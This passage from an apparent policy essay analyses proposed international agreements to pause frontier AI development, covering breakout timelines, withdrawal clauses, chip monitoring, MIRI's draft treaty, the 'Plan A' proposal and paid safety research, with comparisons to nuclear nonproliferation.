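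The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the date. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends in month 10.9. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it is possible at Gan's basic monitoring cost. China's shortage of chips is thus part of what would give Washington time to react.

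The leader must also be willing to restart, and one that is very frightened of AI may not be. When Gan assumes an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race against it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

The model also assumes that the follower is behind. If the follower had secretly kept a forbidden AI model on a few hard drives, it would not have to catch up. It would need only enough chips to run that AI model, and it could take those chips from its own commercial data centres.

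Most importantly for the residue claim, both countries in Gan's agreement sign voluntarily, because they prefer restraint to a race. A coerced state signs to avoid punishment, so it should tolerate more monitoring, but it also gains less from complying. If compliance is worth 2.0 to it instead of 2.5, the chance of catching it in time must rise from 32 to 55 per cent, which takes about twice as much monitoring.

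A threat can replace some of that monitoring. If the stronger state could ensure that a state caught cheating ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, a 38 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Fear of losing any chance of sanctions relief probably restrained Saddam Hussein after 1998. But the threat works only while the weaker state believes it, and a state that expects a breakout to give it a decisive advantage may think it can soon ignore its rival's threats.

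### Overhang and notice

Capability that builds up unused during a pause and becomes available when the pause ends is often called an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates one form of it. In its model, a company developing at full speed uses half its compute to make its AI more capable. If the company waits a year while its compute quadruples, it can repeat the same development with an eighth of its compute. By the same arithmetic, it would need one thirty-second after two years.

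Gan sees this mainly as an opportunity, because the company can use the rest for safety research. In one version, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. A state that wanted to break out could instead use the surplus to repeat the forbidden work. It could do so on an eighth of its chips while the others kept serving customers, which would be harder for inspectors to notice than the diversion of half, or it could use far more chips and finish sooner.

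A state could also leave openly. Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre once it had enough chips to match the members' limit. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, but one company finished a large data centre in about four, so Finke argues that members should be free to respond within that time.

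This is a sensible way to protect members from an outsider, but it hardly addresses the danger from a member. A coerced AI power would already have its data centres and would only need to change what it used them for. If it gave notice after two years of Gan's pause and waited for the notice period to end before starting development, the others would have about nine months before it caught up (four of notice and about five of development). If it started work on the day it gave notice, they would have less than six months.

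North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, left in 2003, and went on to build a bomb. Many members still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. Finke would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That would make it harder to leave lawfully, but a state that had signed under threat might then prefer to cheat in secret, which would give the others less warning.

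### Two plans for the chips and the people

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press all other countries to join.

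Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By a rough calculation, those chips would take two to five years to reach the banned amount. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, so that none went missing on the way to a monitored site.

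The draft goes further than most proposals by restricting research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. A single invention can also bring a large saving. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at that rate.

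Members of the agreement would prohibit work on more capable general AI. Only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan leaves the chips in place and that a state could break out quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this dismantling because people would lose the AI services they already use.

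Plan A comes from the forecasters whose estimates Gan used. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, an American-Chinese agreement that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. AI would then improve under a shared ceiling until the mid-2030s, when both countries would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts.

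The forecasters calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If they are right, the main danger is that a government will seize or misuse the other 98.5 per cent, as it might a declared enrichment plant.

Tom Davidson makes this criticism in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back the software that could exploit it. Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The forecasters think ten times the compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Gan's more cautious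 assumption about compute, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Nobody has observed anything like this, but even the slower version would leave little time for diplomacy.

A stock of unused algorithms could also speed up a breakout. Plan A lets companies study new algorithms if they publish them, and the two governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once.

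Plan A proposes putting each country's computers within the other's reach. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular coded permission from the rival. If one side cheated, the other could disable its chips and destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that either side would retaliate this way, because it would have to detect the cheating within days and then accept the loss of its own data centres. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much working compute as the United States, but after mutual destruction both sides would be left with the chips they had in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many of those.

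Friedman makes a broader objection to both plans in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can reveal whether a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. Plan A at least gives China a reason, since China is behind and gains from an enforced tie. A state that joined only because of a threat would start without one.

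| Part of the reserve | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Stay in use at monitored sites | Move to audited sites within a rival's reach |
| New chips | Governments track them | Governments control them, but total compute grows about 10,000-fold in ten years |
| Algorithms | Research towards superintelligence stops | Research continues in public, but governments ban some uses |
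| Researchers | Must give up the forbidden work | Keep working near the limit |
| Existing models | Stay in use | Improve up to a shared ceiling |

The stricter draft would probably leave a state less ready to break out than Plan A would, because Plan A would keep AI researchers in practice, much as permitted work did for Iraq's missile engineers. But the stricter draft would be much harder to impose on a state with a large AI industry, and the threats needed to impose it might give that state more reason to hide what it could.

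### Shared data centres and promises not to build

An international data centre could guarantee access to computing power for governments that gave up large computers of their own, roughly as the fuel bank in Kazakhstan does with uranium. Under Plan A, similarly, other countries would get data centres on their territory and access to the AI in return for following the rules.

This would satisfy a government that wants AI for its hospitals and companies, but not one that expects its rival to cut it off. The American directive of June 2026 showed how quickly a foreign service can disappear. The centre's location would matter as much as location did in the talks about a shared enrichment plant for Iran. A state could seize a centre on its own soil, and it might find the chips easier to use than unfamiliar centrifuges, unless the chips needed permission from abroad to run. Putting the centre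 elsewhere would remove that risk, but the state would still have its researchers, algorithms and any stored models.

The nearest equivalent of the gold standard would be a promise to have no large national clusters. Countries with few chips could probably make that promise easily, as the UAE did with enrichment. The United States and China would have to give up or internationalise clusters they already own, which is closer to what Washington demanded of Taiwan in 1988.

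Such a promise would not restrict people or software, so its value would fall as algorithms improved. A limit on cluster size would have to keep getting lower to have the same effect. It would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments might be unable to monitor and should not try to. The promise would therefore need some restriction on research to last.

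### Slower chip growth

Limiting the number of new chips would directly address the problem in Gan's model. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing when the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long it waited before cheating. Cooperation could then continue indefinitely unless something else changed.

Forethought leans towards a form of this approach that bans new data centres and chip factories but allows slow, supervised progress in software. One argument for it is that governments can easily add chips later if the ban proves too strict, but few would agree to destroy chips they had already built. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that a version limiting compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

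The main drawback, according to Forethought, is that AI improved through better software is probably harder to keep safe than AI improved through extra compute, because people may no longer be able to read its reasoning. Better software is also more likely than better hardware to leak to secret projects. A freeze would stop a state's reserve of chips from growing, but it would leave existing chips in place, so a state that already had enough for a breakout would still have them.

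### Paid safety work

A scheme like the grants for Soviet weapons scientists could pay AI researchers to make AI safer instead of more capable. If only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, the group is a manageable size, no larger than the one Western governments helped in the former Soviet Union. However, AI researchers would expect considerably more than $50 a month.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives some support to the idea. In one version, both countries agree to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check that they do it. This lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third, which makes restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting. The follower's catch-up time can then fall to 5.44 months before cooperation fails, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises monitoring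 costs by more than 27 per cent.

This result covers national research programmes, not salaries, and it depends on the model's doubtful assumption that safety research does nothing to help the follower catch up. In reality, the same people would be studying and training similar AI models with similar tools, so they would keep their skills and probably learn things that also made AI more capable. Critics of the Soviet grants complained that the money kept weapons teams together, and this scheme would keep AI teams together almost by design.

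A sponsor could reduce the problem by including foreigners on the teams and moving people between projects. The researchers would keep their knowledge, but a government would find it harder to reassemble a team unnoticed. If several leading researchers suddenly stopped coming to work, their foreign colleagues might know about a breakout before any inspector did.
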